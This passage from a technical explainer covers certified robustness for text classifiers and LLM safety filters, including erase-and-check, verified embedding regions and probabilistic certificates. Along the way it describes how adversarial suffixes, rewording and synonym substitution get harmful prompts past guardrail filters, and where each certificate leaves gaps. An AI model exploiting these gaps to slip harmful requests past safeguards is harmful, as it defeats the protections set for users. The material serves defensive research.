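Going from 10 to 30 tokens in insertion mode does not seem to raise the false-alarm rate, but the harmless prompts averaged only 14 tokens. Most had little left to erase after the first ten, so the test is weak evidence about the false-alarm rate for prompts of several hundred tokens. The sample is also small. A pass rate of 98.3% means two false alarms in 120 prompts, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.2% to 6%.

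Checking only some of the shortened versions saves time but weakens the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the versions in suffix mode, with d = 20. This caught more than 90% of harmful prompts with added suffixes, in less than 0.03 seconds each. But the original harmful prompt is among the versions checked only 30% of the time, so the proof guarantees a detection rate of just 30%, even with a perfect filter. The search program had chosen the suffixes to fool the filter alone, and suffixes chosen to fool the whole procedure might evade detection more often.

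### How false alarms accumulate

Each extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If the filter wrongly flags each version with probability a, and its mistakes are independent, the false-alarm rate over m checks is

1 − (1 − a)^m

With 21 checks at 1% each, this is 1 − 0.99^21, or 19%. With the 611 checks of the insertion mode, it is 99.8%.

In practice, a filter's mistakes on different versions of a prompt are not independent, because the versions share most of their words. A filter may wrongly flag nearly every version of a harmless prompt about the history of poisons and no version of one about Marie Curie. If the same 1% of harmless prompts caused all the false alarms, the overall rate would stay at 1% however many versions the filter checked. At the other extreme, if at most one version of each prompt caused a false alarm, the rate for 21 checks would be 21%.

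DistilBERT's results are much closer to the lower end. A 14-token prompt has about 105 versions in insertion mode. If the filter had wrongly flagged each version independently 1% of the time, it would have blocked 65% of such prompts, but erase-and-check blocked 1.7%. The mistakes may overlap, or the filter may make very few on any version, since DistilBERT alone made none on the 120 full prompts.

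Kumar and colleagues included shortened versions of harmless prompts, labelled harmless, in DistilBERT's training data, which probably helped it avoid flagging harmless prompts by mistake. They also told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was too short or incomplete. Neither step weakens the guarantee as long as the filter still flags the complete harmful prompts, because the proof relies only on how the filter classifies those.

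Developers who can't accept more false alarms must raise the filter's threshold, which lowers the guaranteed detection rate. Take the earlier filter with normally distributed scores, which catches 75% of harmful prompts at 1% false alarms, and suppose that shortened versions of harmless prompts score like any other harmless text. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1% over 21 independent checks, each check can have a false-alarm rate of at most 0.048%. The threshold then rises from 2.33 to 3.30, and the guaranteed detection rate falls to 38%. If all versions of a harmless prompt had the same score, the threshold could stay at 2.33 and the guaranteed detection rate at 75%.

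The guarantee causes some false alarms. If the filter flags "How do I make a bomb", erase-and-check must also flag "How do I make a bomb shelter", which only adds one word. In insertion mode, it must flag "How do I make a bath bomb" too. A better filter can't prevent these errors without letting the shorter prompt through.

Requiring a majority of the versions to look harmful would prevent many of these errors, but the guarantee would cover fewer added tokens. Kumar and colleagues proved that, however good the filter is, a majority rule over the same suffix versions cannot guarantee protection against more than d/2 added tokens, which is ten when d = 20.

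ChatGPT's harmless prompts were also easy to classify. Chao and colleagues used 100 harmless requests on the same topics as 100 harmful ones, and found that erase-and-check did not substantially increase refusals by two language models. One of them, Llama 2, already refused more than 60% of these harmless requests, which left less room for an increase. Their filter was Meta's guardrail model Llama Guard, which had a false-alarm rate of 9% and missed 61% of harmful cases in a separate test that included the language models' answers. A filter that misses most harmful prompts can guarantee only a low detection rate.

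### Taking the highest score

A detector can sometimes get a similar guarantee against added suffixes from a single run. Suppose it gives each position in the prompt a harm score that depends only on the text up to that point, as is possible with left-to-right language models. Appended tokens then leave the earlier scores unchanged, so they can lower the average score but not the highest one.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares the two rules. A detector that averaged scores over positions flagged every unaltered harmful prompt, but none after the addition of suffixes found by a search for ones that would fool it. A detector that used the highest score, with its threshold set for 1% false alarms, still flagged every prompt with a suffix. Because the suffixes were chosen to fool the averaging detector, this result alone doesn't show that the highest-score detector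 is robust, but the argument about unchanged scores applies to any suffix. It doesn't apply to text added earlier in the prompt, which can change every score after it. Longer harmless prompts also have more positions that might score high by chance, so false alarms can accumulate here too.

### The original must still be there

Erase-and-check's guarantee covers only tokens added to a harmful request. If the adversary replaces or removes even one word of the original request, erasing tokens can't recover it, and the proof no longer applies. The filter may still catch the new wording, but its result on the original wording doesn't guarantee that.

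Chao and colleagues found that erase-and-check could work well outside its guarantee. They tested it with d = 20 on prompts that four published attacks had produced against undefended language models. One attack, which uses a second language model to refine its prompts, had succeeded on 69% of requests to the chatbot Vicuna, and erase-and-check reduced this to 0%. The strongest attack on average had succeeded on 78% to 93% of requests, depending on the model, and still succeeded on 8% to 25% with erase-and-check. None of the attacks had been adapted to the defence, so Chao and colleagues treat such success rates as lower bounds on what an adversary could achieve.

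Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check on 100 prompts that expressed the harmful request throughout the text, with no separate block to erase. Across six language models, the average attack success rate was 13.3% without a defence and 13.2% with erase-and-check, whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so only the other two could improve. With erase-and-check, the success rates for those two fell from 24% to 20% and from 56% to 43%, but three of the other four models answered between 1% and 11% of the prompts. A filter that only blocks prompts can't cause such an increase, so changes of this size may come from randomness in the models' answers or differences between the test runs.

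## Guarantees about regions of the network's internal representation

None of the certificates described so far covers paraphrases. But a network turns every text into an activation, a vector of numbers, and texts with similar meanings often have similar vectors. Some researchers enclose the vectors of known examples in a region and try to prove that the network gives every point in it the same label. The guarantee covers any text whose vector falls inside the region, even if nobody anticipated its wording.

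Interval bounds computed through a whole network also use boxes, but those boxes contain the vector of every text in the perturbation set. A region around known examples may not contain the vector of a reworded text, in which case the proof doesn't apply to that text.

### Boxes around known sentences

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) built such regions for two filters. One must recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which proposed laws would require chatbots to answer truthfully. The other must recognise medical questions, which a chatbot's developers may not want it to answer. In each filter, an existing encoder turns the sentence into a vector, and a small network classifies the sentence using 30 numbers derived from that vector. The two networks were 93.6% and 94.5% accurate on test sentences.

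For each sentence in the class to be recognised, Casadio and colleagues made variants by misspelling it, changing a word or having a program rephrase it. They computed a vector of 30 numbers for the sentence and each variant, then used the lowest and highest value of each number as the sides of a box. To keep the boxes small, they first rotated the axes to follow the directions in which the vectors vary most. For comparison, they drew a cube of fixed size around each sentence's vector. They also drew one box around the whole class and shrank it until it excluded every sentence outside the class.

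For each box, a verification program then tried to prove that the network labels every point in it correctly. In the table, "verified" is the share of boxes for which the program succeeded. "Contained" is the share of newly generated variants of the same sentences whose vectors fell inside at least one box, verified or not.

| Region | Machine questions, verified | Machine questions, contained | Medical questions, verified | Medical questions, contained |
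|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |
| Cube, 0.05 either side of each sentence | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Cube, 0.005 either side of each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Box around each sentence and its variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The small cubes were easy to verify but contained almost no variants, only 10 of 11,209 for the medical questions. Making each side ten times as long multiplies a cube's volume by 10^30, because the space has 30 dimensions. The program could verify hardly any of the larger cubes, which contained many more variants.

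Boxes fitted to the variants reduce this conflict. For the machine questions, they contained more variants than cubes of about the same volume. For the medical questions, the program verified ten times as many boxes as large cubes. A complete verifier raised the share of boxes verified to 11.69% for the machine questions and 61.57% for the medical questions. Training the networks on the worst points inside the boxes raised these shares to 45.12% and 82.24% but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

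The highest shares of sentences inside these boxes, 47.67% and 28.74%, overstate what the proofs cover because they count sentences in boxes that the program could not verify. In a later experiment with other variants, Casadio and colleagues counted only sentences in verified boxes, and the highest shares were 21.65% for machine questions and 70.6% for medical ones. But the numbers of sentences in that test, 44,013 and 15,530, match the numbers of variants used to build the boxes. If these are the same sentences, each verified box contains most of its test sentences by construction. That would explain why the two shares are so close to the shares of boxes verified, 21.89% and 73.47%. Neither experiment measured how often a new user's own wording of a question falls inside a verified box.

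### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it should represent. Most points in a box are not the vector of any sentence, and nobody can run the encoder backwards to find the sentences in the box. A developer could verify every box and still have guarantees only for the known sentences. A box's volume is also a poor guide to how many sentences it contains. The boxes around the machine questions and their variants filled only about 6 × 10^−23 of the space that the dataset spans, yet they contained almost half of the new variants.

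An encoder can also give similar vectors to sentences with different meanings. If a sentence falls inside a verified box for the wrong class, the proof guarantees that the network will mislabel it. For instance, "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", fell inside a verified box for questions about being a machine. In the worst case, Casadio and colleagues found such sentences in 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09%), or about 0.4% of the roughly 744 boxes that the program had verified. They found none in the boxes for medical questions.

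Sentences that fall inside a verified region but don't belong to its class cause false alarms here, because Casadio and colleagues verified only the class that the filter should catch. If developers instead verified regions of supposedly safe sentences, the filter would be certain to let through any dangerous sentence inside them.

The boxes can be wrong if the variants have lost the original meaning. Two annotators checked 50 of the chatbot Vicuna's rephrasings of the machine questions. One judged that the original label was wrong for 20% of them, and the other for 24%. Other rephrasings keep the meaning but are unlike anything a patient would write. For example, Vicuna turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" A box that has to include the vector for such a sentence may be larger than it needs to be.

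The proofs also do not cover the encoder. According to Casadio and colleagues, the best verifiers can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, but the basic version of BERT has about 110 million. They therefore verified only the small network that follows the encoder.

### The worst corner of a box

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to guardrail classifiers. Developers usually test these classifiers by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get harmful text past them. Kezins and colleagues wanted a proof that covers whole regions of harmful content, and made it easy to compute by verifying only the classifier's last layer.

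This layer, the head, does the same calculation as the film-review classifier at the start. It takes the vector x that the rest of the network has computed from the text, and gives the score

f(x) = σ(z), where z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

Suppose a box allows each entry xᵢ to lie anywhere between lᵢ and uᵢ. The sigmoid σ always increases with z, so the score is lowest where z is lowest. The rule for linear sums from interval bounds gives that value:

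z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The lowest score is σ(z_min). This is exact because all the terms reach their minimum at the same corner of the box, and no further layers widen the range. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of entries.

Take two harmful texts with the vectors (0.6, −0.2) and (1.2, 0.4), and a head with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. The smallest box around the two vectors is [0.6, 1.2] × [−0.2, 0.4]. The first weight is positive and the second negative, so the worst corner is (0.6, 0.4):

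z_min = 2 · 0.6 − 1 · 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, and σ(0.3) = 0.574

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags every point in the box. Verification researchers call this result UNSAT, short for "unsatisfiable", because no point satisfies the condition for a failure. With a threshold of 0.6, the worst corner scores too low to be flagged, so the result is SAT, which means the classifier fails on at least one point in the box.

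The two texts score 0.711 and 0.818, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.6 flags both. The failing corner combines the first entry of one text's vector with the second entry of the other's. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the box to fit the vectors, as Casadio and colleagues did. They also rotate the weights to match, which leaves all the scores unchanged. In this example, the rotated box shrinks to the line between the two vectors. Its lowest score is 0.711, so the result at a threshold of 0.6 becomes UNSAT.

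### Average coverage from a Gaussian mixture

Kezins and colleagues also describe harmful content with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of K normal distributions that they fit to the vectors of known harmful texts. Distribution c has a weight π_c, a centre μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. If x follows a normal distribution, so does z, since z is a linear function of x. The share of the mixture that scores above a threshold τ is

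coverage = Σ π_c · Φ( (w·μ_c + b − ln(τ/(1 − τ))) / √(wᵀΣ_c w) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and ln(τ/(1 − τ)) is the value of z at which the score equals τ.

A single normal distribution can replace the box in the example. If it is centred on (0.9, 0.1) and its two entries are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.15, then z has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.335. At a threshold of 0.6, z has to exceed 0.405, and the coverage is Φ(2.37), or 99.1%. The unrotated box gave SAT at that threshold.

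This percentage is an average, so a point drawn at random from the distribution has a 0.9% chance of scoring too low, but an adversary would search for such points. A normal distribution also extends without limit in every direction, so some of it always lies below the threshold, and a reported coverage of 100% is rounded. Mixture coverage is therefore closer to accuracy under random changes than to robust accuracy.

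Coverage also depends on the shape of the fitted distribution. If the two entries in the example had a correlation of −0.5, coverage would fall to 97.7%, and the uncovered part would more than double. Kezins and colleagues had to ignore such correlations for Llama-3.1-8B because its vectors have so many entries that 10,000 texts are too few to estimate every correlation.

### Results for three guardrail classifiers

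Kezins and colleagues trained classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B on AEGIS 2.0, a collection of labelled examples for guardrails. They tested the classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts from ToxiGen, the collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. They built their regions from 10,000 harmful ToxiGen texts.

Kezins and colleagues used two thresholds for each classifier. The "optimal" threshold maximizes the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate on the 200 test texts. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score among the 100 harmful test texts, which they describe as guaranteeing perfect recall on that set. The false-alarm rates below follow from the precision and recall they report.

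| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.994 |
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.985 |
| Detection rate | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Mixture coverage | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Boxes | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 59% | 83% | 3% |
| Mixture coverage | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
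| Boxes | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The result was SAT in every case, both for a single box around all the harmful texts and for sets of smaller boxes around clusters of them. Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" despite their good test scores, and that red-teaming can't replace verification.

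They also treat the mixture coverage as a sign of how stable each classifier's guarantee is, and consider BERT the most volatile. BERT's rise from 0.55 to 1.00 comes from a much lower threshold, at which it also flags 59 of the 100 harmless texts.

The coverage figures for BERT and Llama-3.1-8B don't match the detection rates. If Llama-3.1-8B flagged only 80% of harmful texts, its chance of catching all 100 in the test would be 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion. For BERT, the gap between 55% and 86% is also far too large to be due to chance in a sample of 100.

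The normal distribution may fit the scores badly. BERT's mixture had only one component, so its coverage depends only on the mean and standard deviation of z. Suppose z is 0.3 above the threshold for 86% of harmful texts and 1.3 below it for the other 14%. The mean is then 0.08 above the threshold, and the standard deviation is 0.56. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation puts 55% of the texts above the threshold, although the classifier flags 86% of them.

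Kezins and colleagues do not reconcile the two sets of figures. They had already run the classifiers on harmful texts from the 10,000 used to build the regions. Counting how many texts in the whole set score above the threshold would estimate the detection rate on such texts to within about one percentage point, without assuming any distribution.

### Why a single box had to fail

If a box contains the vector of even one harmful text that the classifier misses, the result must be SAT. The single boxes contain all 10,000 vectors, and each classifier scored at least one of those texts below both thresholds, so the three single-box results were certain to be SAT before anyone calculated the worst corner. For BERT and GPT-2 at the optimal threshold, the ordinary test had already made SAT very likely, since they missed 14 and 15 of the 100 harmful test texts.

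Kezins and colleagues use the low scores to defend their results. They reply to the suspicion that the boxes are just too large by pointing out that several known harmful texts scored far below the thresholds, so the SAT results reflect real failures. For the single boxes, this is correct. Even the tightest possible convex region, one with no dents or holes, would have failed. Any point x in that region is a weighted average of the known vectors x₁, …, xₙ, with weights λᵢ that are at least 0 and add up to 1. Because z is linear,

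z(x) = λ₁z(x₁) + … + λₙz(xₙ) ≥ the lowest of the z(xᵢ)

So the lowest score in the tightest convex region is the lowest score among the known texts. The result is UNSAT if the classifier flags all of them, and SAT if it misses any.

This defence also shows that the box adds little. With a linear head, running the classifier on the known examples gives the exact answer for the tightest region, and a larger box can only make that answer worse. Casadio and colleagues could not use this shortcut because their networks had a hidden layer, and such a network can have its lowest score between the known points.

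The low-scoring texts that Kezins and colleagues call adversarial misclassifications are ordinary errors on a collection that differs from the training data. Nobody had altered the texts to fool a classifier. One published example is a list of sexist statements followed by an unrelated passage about news articles. A detection rate measured on the same texts would also have revealed such misses.

### Smaller boxes and corners without texts

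The low-scoring texts may not explain the results for the smaller boxes. The clustering method, HDBSCAN, leaves vectors in sparse areas out of every cluster, and these could include the vectors of texts with unusual scores. Kezins and colleagues do not say whether the low-scoring texts lay inside any of the clustered boxes. They also give only one result for each set of boxes, so a SAT result may mean that one box failed or that all of them did.

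Any clustered box that contained a missed text was certain to produce a SAT result. For the other clustered boxes, the failing corner may not correspond to any text, because in a space with many dimensions the worst corner of a box is usually far from every text vector inside it.

Suppose the vectors have 1,000 entries that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Let every weight be 0.1 or −0.1, and let the average z be 20. Then z has a standard deviation of about 3.2, and the lowest z among 10,000 texts is about 8, which gives a score above 0.999, so the classifier flags every text. Each entry ranges over about 3.85 on either side of its mean, and at the worst corner of the box all 1,000 entries are at the unfavourable ends of their ranges. There z is 20 − 1,000 · 0.1 · 3.85 = −365, which gives a score of practically 0, so the result for the box is SAT. Rotating the box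 doesn't help in this example, since the entries already vary independently.

A box can also return SAT because it contains harmless texts that the classifier correctly passes. In a preliminary test, Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 harmful texts and checked which of 200 other texts fell inside. GPT-2's single box contained 83 of the 100 harmful texts, but also 44 or 65 of the 100 harmless ones, depending on how one reads their definition of precision. Even a perfect classifier would have returned SAT for that box, because it would pass those harmless texts. In the classifier test, GPT-2 wrongly flagged 25 of the 100 harmless texts at its optimal threshold. If both tests used the same harmless texts, the box contained at least 19 that GPT-2 correctly passed.

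Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem. Its single box contained few harmless texts but only 23% of the new harmful ones, so even an UNSAT result would not have covered most harmful content of the same kind. Kezins and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models spread their representations of harm over a wide area.

The number of entries explains part of the difference without any such assumption. A new text has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones in a given entry. If the entries vary independently, a new text has an 86% chance of staying inside all the ranges for 768 entries, the vector length of the smallest GPT-2, and a 44% chance for the 4,096 entries of Llama-3.1-8B. The measured 83% for GPT-2 is close to the estimate. Llama-3.1-8B's measured 23% is well below the estimated 44%, so some other cause, perhaps the one that Kezins and colleagues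 suggest, must account for the rest.

### A threshold with "perfect recall"

The pessimistic threshold catches all 100 harmful texts in the test set because Kezins and colleagues set it at the lowest score among those texts. Even if they had chosen the threshold before the test, catching all 100 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three. Because the threshold is the lowest of 100 scores, a new harmful text from the same source has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below it, so we should expect about 98 misses among 9,900 further texts.

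Some harmful texts among the 10,000 scored below the pessimistic thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT (threshold 0.13), 0.002 for GPT-2 (threshold 0.15) and 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B (threshold 0.80). The Llama-3.1-8B classifier detected 100% of the harmful texts in the test set, but it scored at least one harmful text among the 10,000 as almost certainly harmless.

### From a failing point back to a text

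A SAT result identifies a failing vector but not a text that produces it. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can turn such a vector back into a prompt, and that their method can't generate new examples of text that gets past the filter. They see one benefit in this, which is that publishing the results gives adversaries little direct help. But a SAT result alone also can't show that any harmful text gets through. To show that, someone has to find the text, as they did by running the classifiers on known examples.

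An UNSAT result would have a different limitation, because the proof covers only the head. If a box around known harmful vectors is fully verified and an adversary rewords one of the known texts, the head flags the new version as long as its vector is still inside the box. But the proof doesn't limit how far rewording can move the vector. To guarantee that it stays inside, we would need bounds on the rest of the network, including all its attention layers. Kezins and colleagues list this among their limitations and leave the analysis of the whole network to future work.

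They also note that a region can represent only the kinds of harm in the texts used to build it. Their 10,000 examples are all toxic statements, so even an UNSAT result would have given no certificate for prompts about self-harm or weapons. In defence of the approach, they point out that it needs no change to the classifier and gives the same result every time. Training and verifying all three classifiers also took only about four hours of GPU time.

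## What a certificate leaves unproved

A certified label may still be wrong for some of the allowed versions of a text, and the proof doesn't cover texts outside the perturbation set or the next text the classifier receives. For some classifiers, no known method can compute the worst case in a reasonable time.

### Allowed changes that reverse the meaning

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels "the film was good" as positive, and a certificate proves that inserting any one word won't change the label. The classifier must then also label "the film was not good" as positive, which is wrong. The proof is valid, but the perturbation set includes a sentence with the opposite meaning.

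A classifier with high certified accuracy can be certain to make errors. Suppose inserting one word could reverse the correct label of 300 of 1,000 test reviews. A classifier with a certified accuracy of 80% against one-word insertions has certificates for at least 100 of these 300, because there are only 700 other reviews. The certificates guarantee that its predictions for those 100 stay the same after the insertion, so it mislabels the altered versions. A classifier that labeled every review correctly, both before and after the insertion, would have a certified accuracy of at most 70%.

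In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied excessive invariance, in which a classifier keeps its label even though the correct label has changed. They altered images so that people saw a different class, but kept the changes small enough for existing certificates to cover them. The certified classifiers kept the old label, as certified. Defences against small changes also made classifiers more prone to this error.

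A smaller radius excludes some texts with the opposite meaning, but it also excludes more texts with the same meaning. Any radius around "the film was good" that includes "I enjoyed this movie", which means nearly the same thing, also includes "I hated this movie". Erase-and-check doesn't cover such rewording either. Proofs about regions of activations don't cover the layers that turn a text into an activation.

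### How many substitutions are synonyms

Synonym lists are meant to keep word replacements from reversing a text's meaning, but the lists that programs produce contain many words that are not synonyms in context. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined texts from two search programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes had preserved the meaning. Earlier studies had often asked how similar the original and altered texts were, and people may call two texts similar because they differ in only a few words.

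Morris and colleagues proposed an average rating of 4, or "agree", as the minimum for a valid change. The texts altered by the two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70. One program changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. The program counted this as an error, although a human reader might well label the new wording negative too. An automatic grammar checker also found new errors in 38% of the altered texts.

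Morris and colleagues tightened one program's limits on similarity and grammar to match people's judgements, and its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Much of the vulnerability measured by the looser search therefore depended on changes that people would not accept as preserving the meaning. The remaining successes are better evidence of faults in the classifiers. Adding the original program's texts to the training data reduced accuracy, but adding the stricter version's texts did not.

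Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, used software instead of human judges to check individual replacement words against WordNet, a database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. For example, WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but only "commend" fits the sense in "I highly recommend it". One search program had replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 news items, choosing from WordNet's lists without checking the sense. About 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 75% were synonyms in a wrong one. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

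Lists based on word vectors did worse. Chiang and Lee took the 30 nearest neighbours of each word in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart. On average, the 30 included 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense, 1.55 other forms of the word, and about 27 words that were none of these. Jia and colleagues drew their synonym lists from the same kind of space. Their lists were shorter and filtered, so they are probably better, but these results don't show by how much.

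These counts probably overstate how often replacements change the correct label. The software can misidentify a word's sense, and WordNet omits many acceptable replacements. Even a poor replacement may leave the label correct. For example, a football report with "urge" in place of "recommend" is still about sport. In Kuleshov and colleagues' study, people classified altered texts about as well as the originals.

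Replacing a word can preserve a text's meaning but change its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" can have this effect. Similarly, the correct label for a detector of AI-written text depends on who wrote the text. Testers should therefore ask people whether the correct label has changed, as well as whether the meaning has.

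If a list of substitutes includes unsuitable words, a search that uses them may find failures that no reader would count. Its accuracy figure can then be too low to be an upper bound on robust accuracy for true synonyms. A certificate over the whole list still covers every swap between true synonyms, so Jia and colleagues' certified accuracy of 74.2% on film reviews remains a lower bound for those swaps.

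### From one text to the next

The 74.2% figure is an estimate from 1,000 reviews, with a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way. The estimate applies only to reviews from the same source. If reviewers start writing about other things or in another style, the 742 certificates don't limit how far the share could fall.

Developers can also compute a certificate for each text as it arrives, when an adversary may already have altered it. If the unknown original is within the certified radius of the received text, the classifier gives both the same label. This works for edit distance because the distance is the same in both directions. As Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, the certificate for the received text has to cover removing words when the adversary can only add them.

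In the earlier example of voting with 90% of words deleted and a lead of 90 points, the certificate covered six added words but 21 removed ones. The higher limit for removals can be useful when an adversary may already have added words to a text. If the received text has that lead, the classifier would have given the original the same label even if the adversary had added 21 words. But the certificate proves only that the two labels agree, and both may be wrong.

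### Guarantees that average over texts

Voting certificates take too much computation to run on every incoming text, so Zargarbashi and colleagues replace them with a faster test called a proxy certificate. They run the classifier on one randomly altered copy of the text, and the label passes if its score on that copy is above a cut-off λ. They set λ by computing the full certificate once for each of a few hundred unlabelled examples.

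An example counts as a possible false approval if the proxy approves it but the full certificate doesn't. With n examples, λ is the lowest cut-off for which

(1 + number of possible false approvals) / (n + 1) ≤ α′

Here α is the rate of false approvals that the developers will tolerate, and α′ is a stricter limit that allows for the adversary's changes. Suppose α is 5%, copies lose each word with a probability of 90%, and the adversary may add two words. Then α′ is 5% × 0.9², or 4.05%, and at most 19 of 500 examples may be possible false approvals. The resulting guarantee is

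P[ the adversary has changed the label and the proxy approves it ] ≤ α

The probability is an average over future texts and over the method's random choices, including which examples are used to set λ. The guarantee holds even if the adversary makes the worst change to each text, but only if the original texts come from the same source as the examples.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method mainly on images. Their one text experiment, on AG-News, used RoBERTa and the deletion method of *CERT-ED*. The table gives percentages of all news items.

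| Words changed | Full certificate | Proxy approves | Proxy approves without a full certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3 | 70.7 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 77.9 | 45.2 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 61.8 | 23.9 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 38.8 | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The full certificate covers any edits, while the proxy covers only insertions, so the proxy approves fewer items and protects them against fewer changes. The proxy is probably limited to insertions because of how α′ is calculated. For arbitrary edits, α′ is α − (1 − p^r), where p is the deletion rate and r is the number of edits. If α is 5% and p is 90%, a single edit makes α′ negative, and no cut-off can meet the condition.

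The 5% limit applies to all texts, not just those the proxy approves. At five words, the proxy approved 4.5% of texts, but nearly three-quarters of these had no full certificate. Some of them may still be robust, because the full certificate can miss robust texts and has to cover more kinds of change.

An average over all prompts can hide a filter's complete failure on harmful ones. If 1% of prompts are harmful, an adversary could get every harmful prompt approved, and the overall rate of false approvals would still be within the 5% limit. Developers could set the cut-off using only harmful prompts, but they would need enough representative examples. The guarantee also doesn't account for an adversary's choice of the original wording.

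Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of false approval varies between classes. On images in ten classes, about 6% of all approvals were possible false approvals, but the share was 12% for cats and deer. They recommend the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large collections or deciding when to compute the full certificate. The approval takes one run of the network and the label takes another 50, compared with 2,000 runs for the full procedure in their standard setup.

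### Guarantees that average over changes

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, study random changes to a prompt instead of adversarial ones. Their certificate for a prompt guarantees that the probability of a wrong answer after such a change is at most φ. The changes are meant to preserve the prompt's meaning, and include typing errors, invisible characters and different layouts.

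The certificate depends on the prompt's margin, which measures how far it is on the correct side of the decision boundary. Suppose random changes shift the margin ρ by μ on average, with a variance of ν. In the simplest case, Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, gives the condition

ρ + μ ≥ √(ν/φ)

For example, suppose the margin is 3, the average shift is −1, the standard deviation is 0.5 and φ is 10%. The left-hand side is 2 and the right-hand side is √(0.25/0.1), or about 1.58, so the prompt gets a certificate. If the average shift were −1.5, the left-hand side would be only 1.5 and the prompt would not get one. Zhou and colleagues found that random changes often push a network's outputs in a consistent direction, and they improved robustness by predicting this shift and subtracting it.

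They can also extend the guarantee to new prompts from the same source. If s of m sample prompts have certificates, then with confidence 1 − ψ, the accuracy on randomly changed new prompts is at least

(1 − φ) · (s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m)))

or zero if this is negative. With 70 sample prompts, φ at 10% and ψ at 5%, the bound is only 75% even if all 70 have certificates.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on text classification tasks with three open-weight language models. For each task, they made 200 random variants of each of 200 prompts. The results below are averages, in percent, for the changes to characters and markup.

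| Model | Prompts with a certificate, before correction | After correction | Guaranteed accuracy on new prompts, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.7 | 29.5 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.8 | 13.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 32.4 | 63.8 | 19.0 | 42.8 |

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because each is an average over a different set of tasks. Qwen-3-8B's row covers only three tasks, and the changes did little harm on those. The guarantees are conservative, since the models answered almost all variants of certified prompts correctly when the certificates guaranteed only 90%. However, the certificates rely on a range of shifts estimated from a sample of variants, so they are not complete proofs. The correction also lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts, by about 16% for Llama-3.1-8B, 13% for Olmo-3-7B and 1% for Qwen-3-8B.

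These certificates suit a system whose users make ordinary typing errors, but they don't protect it against someone looking for a failure. With φ at 10%, a certified prompt may have 20 failing variants among 200 equally likely ones, and an adversary needs only one. Every prompt could therefore be certified this way while the worst-case error was 100%.

### When exact answers take too long

Deciding exactly whether a classifier withstands every allowed change can take an impractical amount of computing. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that exact verification of networks with ReLU functions is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

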